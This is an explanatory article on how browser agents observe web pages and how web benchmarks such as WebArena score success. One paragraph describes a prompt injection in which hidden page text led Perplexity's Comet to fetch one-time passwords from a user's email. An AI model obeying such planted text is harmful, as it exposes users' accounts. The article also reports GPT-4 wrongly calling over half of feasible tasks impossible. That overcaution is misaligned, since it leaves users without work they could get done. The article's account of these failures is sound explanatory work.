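# What browser agents observe and how web benchmarks judge task success

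## Background: browser agents, websites as test environments, and success rates

A browser agent is a language model that carries out tasks on websites. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find out when they last bought shampoo or to post a question on a forum, and the model clicks, types and scrolls on the site until it gives an answer or stops. Researchers compare browser agents on web benchmarks, which consist of tasks, the websites on which agents attempt them, and a checker for each task, which is a program that marks an attempt as a pass or a fail. An agent's success rate is the percentage of tasks it passes. This rate depends on the model's ability, how much of each page the model receives, and whether the checker's results match what happened on the website.

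### A run from instruction to answer

A run is one attempt at one task, and papers call its record a trajectory. A language model takes in text or images and produces text, so it needs other software to operate a browser. This software, called the harness, loads the page, converts it into an observation (text, a screenshot or both), passes the observation to the model, and carries out the action the model writes in reply.

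*WebArena* (2023), by Zhou, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced a benchmark of the same name that is now among the most widely used. One of its tasks asks the agent to find an online shop's three best-selling products of January 2023, using the shop's administration pages. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), by Gan, He and colleagues, gives one solution: open the Reports menu, choose Bestsellers, set the period to Month, enter 01/01/23 and 01/31/23 as the dates, run the report and check that it has three rows.

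An agent ordinarily has to find that route by itself. Its first observation might be a text version of the opening page in which every link and button has a number, called the element ID. To open the Reports link, the model writes an action containing that link's number. In WebArena's notation, for example, the model writes `click [1582]` to press a button listed as "[1582] Add to Cart". The harness performs the click, and the website responds, perhaps with a new page. The harness then sends the model a new observation, along with the original instruction and a history of the earlier actions. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, declares itself finished or reaches the step limit. Gan and colleagues allowed 15 or 25 actions, while *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, allowed 50.

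### States, actions and observations

Zhou and colleagues describe a web environment with four components:

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the websites can be in, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $\mathcal{O}$ the set of observations, and $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \rightarrow \mathcal{S}$ the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The transition function is deterministic: the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. (This is a fair description of a private copy of a website. It is a poor one of Amazon, where stock and prices can change while the agent is still reading the page.)

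At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ on the basis of the instruction $i$, the current observation $o_t$, and all its earlier actions and observations. The action produces a new state $s_{t+1}$, from which the harness builds the next observation. When the run is over, a reward function

$$r(\mathbf{a}_1^T, \mathbf{s}_1^T)$$

measures success from the sequence of actions and the sequence of states up to the last step, $T$. The final answer counts as one of the actions.

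The agent chooses actions based on its observations, but the reward function doesn't take observations as input. A checker can therefore use information the agent never received, such as the shop's table of orders. In practice, it uses very little. In one WebArena task, the agent must post a question about whether one needs a car in New York. The checker finds the latest post and looks for the New York forum in its address and the words "a car in NYC" in its text. If the agent also deleted somebody else's post, this checker would still pass the run, even though the website's state would show the deletion.

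The full state, the agent's observation and the checker's evidence overlap only partly. In the best-seller task, the full state includes every order in the shop's database. The agent sees a handful of pages, and the checker compares the final answer with the benchmark's reference answer, written beforehand.

### What the page shows and what the server has stored

A website's state is spread over two places. Page state is what the browser displays, including text typed into a form. Server state is what the website has stored in its database. Suppose an agent must change a product's price from $20 to $25. It opens the product's form and replaces the 20 with 25, so the page now shows the new price. Until the agent presses Save, the database still holds the old price, and customers will still pay $20. A checker that read the unsaved form would find $25 and miss the error that a database query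 would reveal.

Agents sometimes leave a form or edit unfinished. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, and classified 102 failed runs from their best set-up by cause. Eight failed mainly because a required input or a save, submit or confirmation step was missing. In a closely related case, an agent in one of their set-ups had to produce a sales report for February. It typed the correct dates into the form but stopped without running the report, so the reviewers let the failure stand.

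### Self-hosted and live benchmarks

WebArena is a self-hosted benchmark, so researchers run their own copies of the websites. Zhou and colleagues used open-source software to build an online shop, its administration site, a Reddit-like forum, a GitLab site for software projects, a map and a copy of English Wikipedia, and filled them with data sampled from real sites. They distribute the sites as Docker containers, a standard way to package software so that it runs identically on different machines, with scripts that reset everything to a known starting state. They avoided the live web because real sites block bots with CAPTCHAs and change their content and configuration without notice, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly over time. Self-hosting also lets agents place orders and delete reviews without harming anyone, and lets the checker look inside the database.

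Self-hosting limits how many sites a benchmark covers. WebArena has six sites. WebArena-Pro, the most ambitious successor so far, has 20, which is still a tiny sample of the web. Kerboua and colleagues modelled them on services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb.

Maintaining the known starting state also takes work. Kerboua and colleagues point out that WebArena keeps its state between tasks, so a change an agent makes during one task can contaminate a later one. In WebArena-Pro, they reset the sites before every task. Gan and colleagues reset the WebArena sites before each evaluation and still flagged at least one task in which something may have carried over from the previous run.

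A live benchmark sends the agent to real websites. WebVoyager uses sites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 sites, according to *WebChallenger* (2026), a paper that tests an agent on it. Live benchmarks have far wider coverage and use the cluttered pages that people actually visit. But those pages change, so two teams that test their agents six months apart are not using quite the same test. A benchmark team also has no access to Amazon's database, so the run has to be judged from its record, usually by a human reviewer or a second language model, called an LLM judge.

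Agents have tended to score much higher on live benchmarks than on those that use copies of websites. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent*, a page from January 2025, lists 58.1% on WebArena and 87.0% on WebVoyager for the same agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports 67.3% for that model on WebArena-Verified, an edition of WebArena with repaired instructions and checkers, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web. We can't tell from these scores alone whether real websites are easier than copies, because the tasks and the methods of judging also differ. GPT-5.4 also observed both page code and screenshots on WebArena-Verified, but only screenshots on Online-Mind2Web.

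### Success rates, false passes and false fails

If a checker were always right, the success rate would be the share of tasks that the agent completed. Since checkers make mistakes, every run falls into one of four cells:

| | The run completed the intended task | The run did not complete the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker marks a pass** | Correct pass | False pass (false positive) |
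| **The checker marks a fail** | False fail (false negative) | Correct fail |

False passes push the success rate up and false fails push it down. For $N$ runs,

$$\text{measured rate} - \text{true rate} = \frac{\text{false passes} - \text{false fails}}{N}$$

If a checker marks equal numbers of failed runs as successes and successful runs as failures, the benchmark will report exactly the right success rate despite misjudging individual runs. These errors might be tolerable when only the overall rate matters, but they are a much bigger problem for someone who wants to know which tasks an agent can do, or who uses the checker's verdicts to train the next agent.

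In the best set-up of Gan and colleagues, the checker passed 51 of the 165 runs and failed 114. Human reviewers examined the failures and found that 12 of those runs had completed the task. This left 102 runs that the checker had correctly failed and raised the success rate from 30.9% to 38.2%. The reviewers did not re-examine the 51 passes, so the number of false passes is unknown and the review could only raise the success rate.

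### WebArena's first results and the scores of 2026

Several earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence of correct ones, which penalises an agent that reaches the goal by a different route. Zhou and colleagues wanted to test whether the result achieves the goal, which they call functional correctness. They chose the kinds of website by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They then wrote 241 task templates with blanks, such as one for creating an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and filled in the blanks to get 812 tasks. The agent has to find information in some tasks, reach a particular page in others, and create or change something in the rest.

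The best agent of 2023, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks. A small change to the prompt had raised its score. The original prompt told the model to stop if it believed a task was impossible, because some WebArena tasks are. With this instruction, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70%. Zhou and colleagues removed the instruction, and the score rose to 14.41%, although the model then recognised fewer of the impossible tasks.

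For comparison, five computer science students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They succeeded on 78.24% of the tasks and took 110 seconds per task on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the question (for example, giving a distance instead of a travel time), giving incomplete answers or leaving edits unfinished. The success rate comes from five fairly hurried people on a sample of the tasks, so there is no reason to treat it as an upper limit on performance.

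By February 2026 the gap had mostly closed. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 68.0% on the original WebArena, averaged over five runs, with a single model and general-purpose prompts. It listed a system of several cooperating agents at 74.3%. The comparison with 2023 is not quite exact, because Anthropic replaced the language model that judges free-form answers and rewrote its prompt. Anthropic also reported that, given five attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least once on 74.0% of them, so it failed about a quarter of the tasks all five times. Some of those tasks may be too hard for the model, and on others the checker may be rejecting correct work, but the score does not distinguish between the two.

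Success rates are lower again on newer, harder self-hosted tests. On WebArena-Pro, released in November 2026, the highest score Kerboua and colleagues obtained was 62.3%, reached by both OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. They report a score for each combination of agent and model, and caution that a difference in score generally cannot be credited to either one alone.

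The harness can greatly affect an agent's success rate. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) connected one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to WebArena-Verified through four interfaces, and its success rate ranged from 26.4% to 67.9%. The lowest score came from an interface designed for web search, which stores pages as cleaned text and so tends to lose the buttons and input fields an agent needs. The highest came from the researchers' own interface, which lists each control with the label that explains it.

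## The DOM, the accessibility tree and the screenshot

Every observation leaves out part of the page, as the web-search interface in Kim and colleagues' test did. Which part is missing depends on how the harness builds the observation from one or more of three sources. The DOM (Document Object Model) is the browser's full tree of a page's elements, which a model usually receives as HTML, the code web pages are written in. The accessibility tree is a smaller tree that the browser builds for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. A screenshot is an image of what the browser window displays.

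### One page fragment in three forms

Suppose a shop's page displays a price, a button for buying the product and a heart-shaped icon for saving it to a wish list. The price appears only inside an image, and the developers gave neither the image nor the heart a text label. The HTML might look like this:

```html
<div class="product-card">
  <div class="price-wrap">
    <img src="/img/p-8841.png">
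  </div>
  <div class="actions">
    <button class="btn btn-primary"><span>Add to Cart</span></button>
    <a class="icon icon-heart" href="/wishlist/add/8841"></a>
  </div>
  <input type="hidden" name="form_key" value="x7Qp2">
</div>
```

The accessibility tree has three lines when written as text. The numbers are element IDs, and empty quotation marks mean an element has no name.

```
[212] image ''
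[214] button 'Add to Cart'
[216] link ''
```

The screenshot would look roughly like this:

```
  $24.99
  ┌───────────────┐
  │  Add to Cart  │   ♡
  └───────────────┘
```

A model can read the button's words in the HTML and guess what the heart does from `icon-heart` and the link's address. It can't read the price in the image, because the HTML contains only the image file's address. The accessibility tree gives the button's name but doesn't indicate what the image shows or where the link leads. The screenshot shows the price and the heart, but not the link's address or the hidden `form_key` field, which holds data for the website's own use.

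### The DOM

When a browser loads a page, it converts the HTML into a tree in which elements contain other elements, as the `div` called "actions" contains the button. Scripts then add, change and remove elements, so the tree can soon differ from the file the server sent. A harness can get the current tree through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), Chrome's debugging interface.

BrowserGym, introduced in *WorkArena* (2024), a paper on office tasks, is an open-source harness that runs several web benchmarks through one interface. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues explain in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) that it supplies the DOM almost unchanged and leaves each agent's developer to filter it and turn it into text. BrowserGym does add an ID to every element and record the element's position, size and the fraction of it that is visible.

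The DOM includes content far below the visible part of the page, the addresses of links, and text that no human visitor would notice. This creates a security problem. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, recounts how the security team at Brave, a browser company, hid instructions for Perplexity's AI browser Comet in white text on a white background and in HTML comments. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it followed the hidden instructions and took actions such as fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. (An accessibility tree would omit the comments but keep the white text.)

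The other problem is length, because much of a page's HTML controls its appearance or serves its scripts. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, describes a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML, with the label, input box and error message scattered among nested containers and decorative elements. Pages in Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded tasks on 137 real websites, have 2,473 DOM nodes on average, according to *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026). Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that a page's raw HTML can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Most models in 2024 could accept somewhat more than 100,000 tokens, and researchers who trained their own open models often had room for only 8,000.

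The length and complexity of a page's code have little to do with how clear the page looks, so a redesign can make a page easier to use on screen but harder to follow as text. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) presents a wiki, a news site and a shop in six designs each, most modelled on different eras of the web, with the same content and tasks. The oldest designs are awkward on screen. Some have the search box at the bottom of the page, and long articles lack a table of contents. Yet their HTML and accessibility trees tend to be simpler than those of the design based on today's web, which has icon-based search controls and pop-up advertisements.

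### The accessibility tree

Browsers built accessibility trees long before AI agents used them. According to its developers, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, watches for changes to the DOM and the page's layout, queues the resulting updates, and pushes them to a stored copy of the tree that other software can query quickly. Each node has a role, such as button, link or heading, and usually a name, which is the text that a screen reader would announce. It may also have states and properties, such as whether a menu is open or a field is required.

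This removes most of the clutter. Vardanyan's "Total Weight (kg)" field shrinks from over 100 lines to two, one for the heading and one for the text box. The second line gives the text box's name and shows that the field is required and that the cursor is in it.

According to Kwon and Lee, BrowserGym requests the full tree through CDP, removes nodes that have no accessible content, and writes each remaining node on its own line in the form `[id] role name value`. Indentation shows which nodes contain which. In the shop example, the three `div` containers have no name or properties, so BrowserGym drops them, and the image, button and link appear as a flat list.

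Other software makes different choices at the same steps. By default, Puppeteer, a browser-automation library, keeps only the nodes it classes as "interesting" and leaves out iframes, which are pages embedded inside other pages. An agent using these defaults would not receive a payment form that a shop embeds in an iframe. Code derived from WebArena on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, deletes repeated nodes and uses each element's position and size on the page to remove those outside the visible area.

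Kwon and Lee make three changes to BrowserGym's procedure. They give every node an ID that stays the same while the page changes, using either Chrome's internal node number or BrowserGym's own ID, so that their software can match nodes from one step to the next. They keep an empty container if it has at least two branches with something visible in each. And where an image or link has no name, they add the address of the image file or the link's destination. The shop example would then look roughly like this:

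```
[210] generic
    [212] image '' src='/img/p-8841.png'
    [213] generic
        [214] button 'Add to Cart'
        [216] link '' href='/wishlist/add/8841'
```

The outer container remains because it holds both the price and the group of controls, and the inner one remains because it holds both the button and the heart. On a page with 40 products, this grouping would show which image belongs with which button. In BrowserGym's version, the model would have to work that out from the order of 120 consecutive lines. The link's address also makes the heart's purpose fairly clear. The price is still missing because the image file's name doesn't contain it.

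Even two trees of the same page can differ considerably. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares a "rich" and a "simple" tree of WebArena's shop administration page. In the rich tree, the control for choosing a store reads `[12]: button 'All Store Views' hasPopup: menu` and follows the text "Scope:". In the simple tree, it reads `[12]: <button> "All Store Views"`, without "Scope:" or the information that the button opens a menu. The simple tree also omits an unnamed link, `[10]: link ''`, and a menu entry called "System", so an agent reading only that tree could not find the System menu. However, Shen and colleagues note that the rich tree is much longer, which makes it harder to train a model on.

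When a paper says its agent "used the accessibility tree", the tree may therefore cover the whole page or only the visible part, and it may or may not include states, static text, containers and embedded pages. AgentLab, a toolkit that accompanies BrowserGym, has separate settings for marking elements as visible or clickable, adding their coordinates, and removing everything off screen.

### When a site labels its elements badly

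The accessibility tree depends on what a site's developers supply. A button with words on it gets its name from those words. An icon or image usually needs a separate text label, and if the developers leave it out, screen reader users and browser agents that rely on the tree both lack a name for it.

Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders and content management systems, including buttons that open date pickers and menus. He also found tooltips and help text that developers had placed at the end of the page's code, with no reference to the fields they explain. A person sees such a tooltip beside its field, but in the accessibility tree it comes after everything else, so the model may not connect it to the field.

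When a dialog opens on top of a page, the accessibility tree may still list the buttons behind it without indicating that they are covered. The agent may then try to click one of those buttons. It may also fail to identify the control that opens a hidden menu.

Some applications, such as Google Sheets, Figma and Canva, expose hardly any elements because they draw much of their interface on a canvas, a single element whose contents are pixels rather than DOM nodes. A spreadsheet cell drawn this way has no node of its own, so it has no role, name or ID.

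Developers of agents have tried to fill some of these gaps. One small open-source tool, documented on pkg.go.dev, a directory of Go software, runs text recognition on images without a name and on links and buttons that seem to consist only of an icon. In the shop example, it could recover "$24.99" from the price image but would probably get nothing from the heart, which contains no text.

Self-hosted benchmarks may understate how often these problems occur. Kwon and Lee chose WebArena partly because its sites produce consistent accessibility trees, which makes comparisons cleaner. They acknowledge that real websites vary more and that their method gets weaker clues from canvas pages and pages whose code doesn't identify what each element is.

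### Shortening the page

Accessibility trees can also be too long. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that some exceed 100,000 tokens. Size varies a lot even among WebArena's pages. In Kwon and Lee's examples, a page with driving directions has 176 nodes and a forum discussion has 4,151. Most harnesses therefore prune the page by removing parts of the DOM or the tree before the model receives them.

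The simplest way to shorten a page is to cut off the end. AgentLab's default strategies for an overlong prompt include dropping earlier steps from the history and truncating the page from the bottom. Truncating the page is predictable and takes little compute, but it may remove an order's total, the link to the next page of results or, on one of Ishmam and Marino's older designs, the search box.

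WebArena offers the option to include only the content inside the viewport instead, the part of the page that currently fits in the browser window. The agent can scroll to get the rest, but scrolling uses up steps, and the agent has to infer that the unseen content might be useful.

Kwon and Lee describe several more selective methods, which try to keep what matters for the task. In Prune4Web, a language model writes a small program that filters elements by keyword. In LCoW, a separately trained model extracts the relevant elements and adds explanations to them. AgentOccam rewrites elements in a simpler text format and selects important ones to carry over from step to step. Another method thins out the DOM while preserving its hierarchy.

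Much of a page can be removed. In the Mind2Web recordings, pages had thousands of elements, but the median number of actions on a page during a task was six. Some of the other elements may still have been useful, since the answer can be in a sentence that the agent never clicks.

Region4Web, Kwon and Lee's own system, groups elements into regions before deciding what to keep. One small model divides the tree into parts that each have a function, such as a search form or a product card. Another small model writes a short description of each region's purpose and current state. When the agent arrives on a page, its main language model reads these descriptions and selects the regions that seem relevant to the task. The agent then receives the selected regions in full, and for each of the others only a phrase such as "site navigation menu". With four different language models, this reduced the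 average observation from 6,437 tokens to 3,671. (The effect on success rates comes up in the next section.)

Since the selection can go wrong, the agent has an action, `view_all`, that restores the whole page. In a test with GPT-5.1, the agent used it in 38.1% of tasks, so the first selection often seemed insufficient. Kwon and Lee also examined 50 failed runs, each of which could have several causes of failure. They found errors in selecting regions in 10% of the runs and attributed 90% at least partly to the agent's choice of actions.

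A harness can also save space by not sending the same content twice. Kwon and Lee found that 52.9% of the recorded actions that stayed on a page neither added nor removed DOM elements, and 74.4% changed fewer than 5% of the elements. Region4Web therefore analyses a page once, on arrival, and then updates only what has changed. Kwon and Lee's measure counts elements that appear or disappear, so an action that changes a value inside an existing element could count as no change.

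### The screenshot

A screenshot is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values. It normally covers just the viewport, though agents that operate a whole computer may receive the entire desktop. Models accept images only up to a certain size or level of detail, and small text may become illegible if the harness shrinks the screenshot to fit.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list what a screenshot adds to the DOM and the accessibility tree: overlapping elements, background colours, fonts and the contents of images. In the shop example, it adds the price. It would also show whether a dialog covers the button, or whether a number is red to mark an overdrawn account. A screenshot also shows what is drawn on a canvas, about which the text observations contain almost no information.

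A screenshot doesn't show content further down the page, the options in a closed menu, the destination of a link or the value of a hidden field. It also shows the page at only one moment. Vardanyan points out that people time their clicks by watching progress bars, animations and other movement, whereas an agent that receives occasional still images may act too early or click where something used to be.

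### Element IDs and coordinates

The observation affects what the agent can do as well as what it can read. With an accessibility tree, it can name an element by its ID. With a plain screenshot, it has to give the position of the point it wants to click. In BrowserGym's notation, the two ways of pressing "Add to Cart" might be:

```
click("214")
mouse_click(x=710, y=430)
```

Element numbering predates WebArena. MiniWoB++, an earlier collection of small web tasks, supplied a screenshot and a list of visible DOM elements. Each element had an integer called a `ref`, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Observation Space*.

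Zhou and colleagues describe choosing an element by its ID as an $n$-way classification problem. If the observation lists $n$ elements, the agent selects one of $n$ options, and the harness takes care of finding it on the page. With coordinates, the agent must locate the element itself. Suppose that an element's left edge is at $l$ and its top edge at $t$, and that it is $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high. A click at $(x, y)$ lands on it if

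$$l \le x < l + w \quad \text{and} \quad t \le y < t + h.$$

If the button in the example is 140 pixels wide and 40 high, with its top left corner at (640, 410), then its centre is at (710, 430), and the agent can miss that point by up to 20 pixels vertically and still hit the button. A date in a pop-up calendar may be only 24 pixels wide and high. In a viewport of 1,280 by 720 pixels, that is 1/1,600 of the image, and a click 13 pixels off centre selects a different day.

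Vardanyan reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's Atlas browser, which seemed to rely on screenshots, frequently chose the wrong day on such calendars and sometimes spent several minutes on repeated attempts. This is one developer's account of a system now over a year old, with no count of successes and failures. GPT-5.4 scored high on Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots, which suggests that locating targets is no longer a general obstacle, although small and crowded controls may still cause errors.

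Some developers have tried to make coordinates easier by laying a grid over the screenshot, so the agent can write something like "click 4x7". Vardanyan found that this fails on the same crowded pages. A square large enough to be easy to name may contain several dates.

An agent that selects elements by ID can't select one that the harness has pruned, because pruned elements have no ID in the observation. An ID also doesn't guarantee that a click will work. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show an agent trying to click Google's search button while a menu of suggested searches covers it. Playwright, the library that BrowserGym uses to operate the browser, blocks the click and returns an error message, which BrowserGym includes in the next observation. A click at the button's coordinates would have landed on whatever covered it, probably one of the suggestions.

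IDs can also go out of date. If the page changes after the harness builds the observation, the number the agent chooses may no longer refer to anything. Kerboua and colleagues list such stale references and obstructed clicks among the problems that disrupted coding agents on WebArena-Pro.

The agents in that test had tools for both methods. Across 1,500 runs with five combinations of agent and model, they clicked on elements by reference 18,053 times and by coordinates 639 times. They asked for a text snapshot of the page 2,367 times and for a screenshot 215 times. But they dragged by coordinates more often than by element, 254 times to 59. This is probably because a drag often ends at an arbitrary point, as in Penpot, the benchmark's design program, rather than on a named element. These counts don't establish that one method is more accurate.

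### Set-of-Marks and mixed observations

Set-of-Marks lets a model refer to elements in a screenshot by ID. The harness finds the elements the agent can act on, looks up their positions, and draws a numbered box around each one on the screenshot. The model then answers with a number, and the harness finds the matching element in the DOM. BrowserGym makes this easy because the positions it records match the screenshot's pixels exactly, and it flags which elements should get a box.

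In the shop example, the button would be numbered 214 and the heart 216. The model could then read the price, recognise the heart and click it by number, which it couldn't do with any of the three original observations. The method still depends on the DOM. The harness may not number an element if the code doesn't indicate that it is clickable, and it doesn't number the cells of a spreadsheet drawn on a canvas.

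Crowded pages cause trouble here too. Vardanyan shows a date picker in which every day has its own label, and the labels overlap and cover the dates the model needs to read. He concludes that the technique works well on pages with relatively few controls, and recommends combining the accessibility tree with selected screenshots.

Many harnesses now send both text and an image. Shen and colleagues give their agent an accessibility tree and a Set-of-Marks screenshot. They tell the model in the prompt that the tree sometimes contains more elements than the screenshot, and that it can safely select the extra elements without scrolling. One of the standard agents in WebArena-Pro receives the same combination.

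Sending both takes up more of the model's limited input. Shen and colleagues keep only the three most recent observations, along with a record of all the agent's actions. BrowserGym builds each observation from the current page alone. If the agent reads a price on one page and needs it six pages later, the model must have written it down at the time.

Mixed observations also make experiments harder to interpret. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on the business software Salesforce, tested browser agents and general computer-use agents on the same tasks. The browser agents received a Set-of-Marks screenshot and a text list of each element's number, attributes and label, and had 19 possible actions. The computer-use agents received a screenshot of the whole desktop and had a different set of 15 actions. The two groups also used mostly different models. A difference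 in their scores could therefore come from the observation, the actions or the model.

### Audio and video

Neither a tree nor a screenshot contains what someone says in a podcast or does in a video. In WebArena-Pro, 79 of the 300 tasks involve such material. Kerboua and colleagues add each audio or video file to the accessibility tree as a node, so the agent can find the file's address in the same text that lists the page's buttons and links.

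The agent can then call `transcribe` with that address and a start and end time. A speech-recognition model transcribes the segment, and the harness adds the transcript to the next accessibility tree as an extra node. For video, the agent can call `extract_frames`, which returns a chosen number of evenly spaced still images. Models that can process sound and video directly can also use `listen` and `watch`, which send them the segment itself.

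In one task, the agent had to determine whether a video about electronic components showed any soldering. It first requested a transcript, which had no mention of soldering. It then asked for ten frames, two of which, at about 129 and 145 seconds, showed a soldering iron in use, and it correctly answered yes.

Kerboua and colleagues also identified 43 tasks that an agent could not solve from titles, descriptions or thumbnails. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14.0% of these without the media tools and 48.8% with them.

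Still frames omit whatever happens between them. In another task, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro had to count how many times a rapper appeared holding a Sprite. It extracted frames 12 times and answered 11; the correct count was 9. Kerboua and colleagues classify this as a counting error because the agent had obtained images from the video. But evenly spaced frames don't show where one appearance ends and the next begins, so the agent had to infer that as well.

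## What controlled comparisons of observations have found

To measure how much an observation matters, researchers run one model on the same tasks and change only what it receives about each page. A fair comparison also keeps the available actions, step limit and token budget the same. An agent that can perform four actions per step can do far more in 20 steps than an agent that performs one. A long observation also leaves less room for the agent's history, so a low score may come from missing history rather than a problem with the observation itself.

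Actions are the hardest part to hold constant, because an agent without element IDs has to click by coordinates. Most experiments therefore compare combinations of an observation type and the actions that go with it.

Chance matters too. If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent runs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, this is 7.6 percentage points either way for the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, 3.4 for WebArena's 812 tasks, and 1.8 for a benchmark with 2,910. (Experiments that run the same tasks under both conditions can detect somewhat smaller differences, because both conditions include the same easy and hard tasks.)

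### The same components in four modes

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,910 short tasks, each about one component of a web page, such as a date picker, a slider or a table with filters. In one task, the page has three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter Invoices to late payments in euros and press that table's Apply button. A program checks the component's final state, so a run fails if the agent filters the wrong table or doesn't press Apply. A person needs 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task on average, and the agents were allowed 20 steps.

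Three of the modes use the same harness, based on BrowserGym, and allow one action per step. In the tree mode, the agent receives an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and selects elements by ID. In the Set-of-Marks mode, it receives a screenshot with numbered labels and selects elements by ID. In the pixel mode, it receives a plain screenshot and clicks by coordinates. The fourth mode uses browser-use, an open-source framework that supplies screenshots, information from the DOM and a larger set of tools. Because browser-use can perform up to four actions per step, or 80 within the step limit, Guan and colleagues treat it as a reference point rather than a like-for-like competitor.

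The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed:

| Model | Pixels only | Set-of-Marks | Tree and screenshot | browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 | 54.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 87.0 |

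The six models average 81.3% with the tree, 74.2% with Set-of-Marks and 68.2% with pixels. But the effect of the observation mode varies widely by model. GPT-5 mini loses 34 points when it goes from the tree to pixels, while GPT-5.4 gains two. A seventh model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, passed only 12.6% of the tasks from pixels in its own harness, even though its developers trained it to operate graphical interfaces.

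GPT-5.4 did slightly worse in the tree mode than in the pixel mode, which is surprising because the tree mode also includes a screenshot. The cause must be either the extra text or the need to act through element IDs. The model did even worse with Set-of-Marks, scoring 6.8 points below plain pixels. Guan and colleagues suggest that the labels add clutter and an unnecessary step for a model that can already locate what it wants to click. Weaker models benefited from the labels. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 29.6 points higher with them.

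None of the modes supplies the tree without a screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show how well these models would do from text alone. It may also underestimate the pixel mode, because Guan and colleagues used OpenAI's general chat interface rather than its dedicated one for computer use, and BrowserGym doesn't draw a mouse cursor on its screenshots. They ran each combination once, but when they repeated a sample of 278 tasks, the scores moved by at most 1.4 points and the ranking stayed the same.

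### Clutter, sliders and drag-and-drop

Guan and colleagues also varied the surroundings of each component. A moderate amount of clutter on the page lowered the average pixel score by 14.3 points and the average tree score by 0.2. Tighter spacing lowered the pixel score by 13.6 points and the tree score by 4.5. Clutter reversed the ranking for GPT-5.4, which passed 86.1% of tasks from pixels and 81.6% with the tree on uncluttered pages, but 72.6% from pixels and 82.3% with the tree on moderately cluttered ones. The overall result for GPT-5.4 therefore depends on how many cluttered pages the benchmark contains.

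The best mode also depends on the component. These are average pass rates over the six models for five of the benchmark's 14 groups:

| Type of component | Pixels only | Set-of-Marks | Tree and screenshot | browser-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and navigation | 83.1 | 89.9 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Dates and times | 59.4 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| Advanced editors | 46.4 | 49.7 | 67.8 | 83.6 |
| Precise continuous values | 56.2 | 53.9 | 53.8 | 74.0 |
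| Drag-and-drop | 57.4 | 31.8 | 72.1 | 29.7 |

Browser-use leads in four of the five groups and comes last on drag-and-drop. It acts on DOM elements, which works well for filling in a field but can't reproduce dragging a card across a project board. Set-of-Marks does almost as badly on drag-and-drop, although the tree mode, which also uses element IDs, scores highest. This is possibly because the drop target often isn't clickable, so the harness doesn't number it.

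Sliders and similar controls are difficult in every mode. Agents usually find the right control but can't work out how far to move it, and they overshoot and undershoot until they run out of steps. Moving the divider between two panes of a window, which takes a person a single drag, has an average pass rate of 38.3%. The divider is a thin line, so it is a small target in a screenshot, and some pages don't present it as a control in the tree.

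Structured text helped on more tasks than it hurt. Guan and colleagues found 123 tasks that models usually passed in the tree mode and usually failed from pixels, and 52 with the opposite result.

The differences grow on harder tasks. On a second set of 912 difficult tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 84.5% with browser-use and 60.9% from pixels, a gap of 23.6 points compared with 9.8 in the main set. Guan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 only on this harder set and only from pixels, and it passed 65.4%.

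### Old and new versions of the same websites

The tasks in *ComponentBench* take a few seconds, and most use current interface designs. Ishmam and Marino tested longer tasks on the six designs of their wiki, news site and shop. Their 231 goals make 1,386 tasks across the designs, and the reported results average three runs. They used small open models that researchers can run on their own machines.

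These models did far better with text than with images. Qwen-3 VL 8B, which can process both text and images, succeeded on 24.3% of tasks with HTML, 23.0% with the accessibility tree, about 12% with Set-of-Marks and 0.6% with plain screenshots. Gemma-3 12B did best with the accessibility tree (18.3%) and worst with plain screenshots (8.8%). People succeeded on 97.1% of the tasks.

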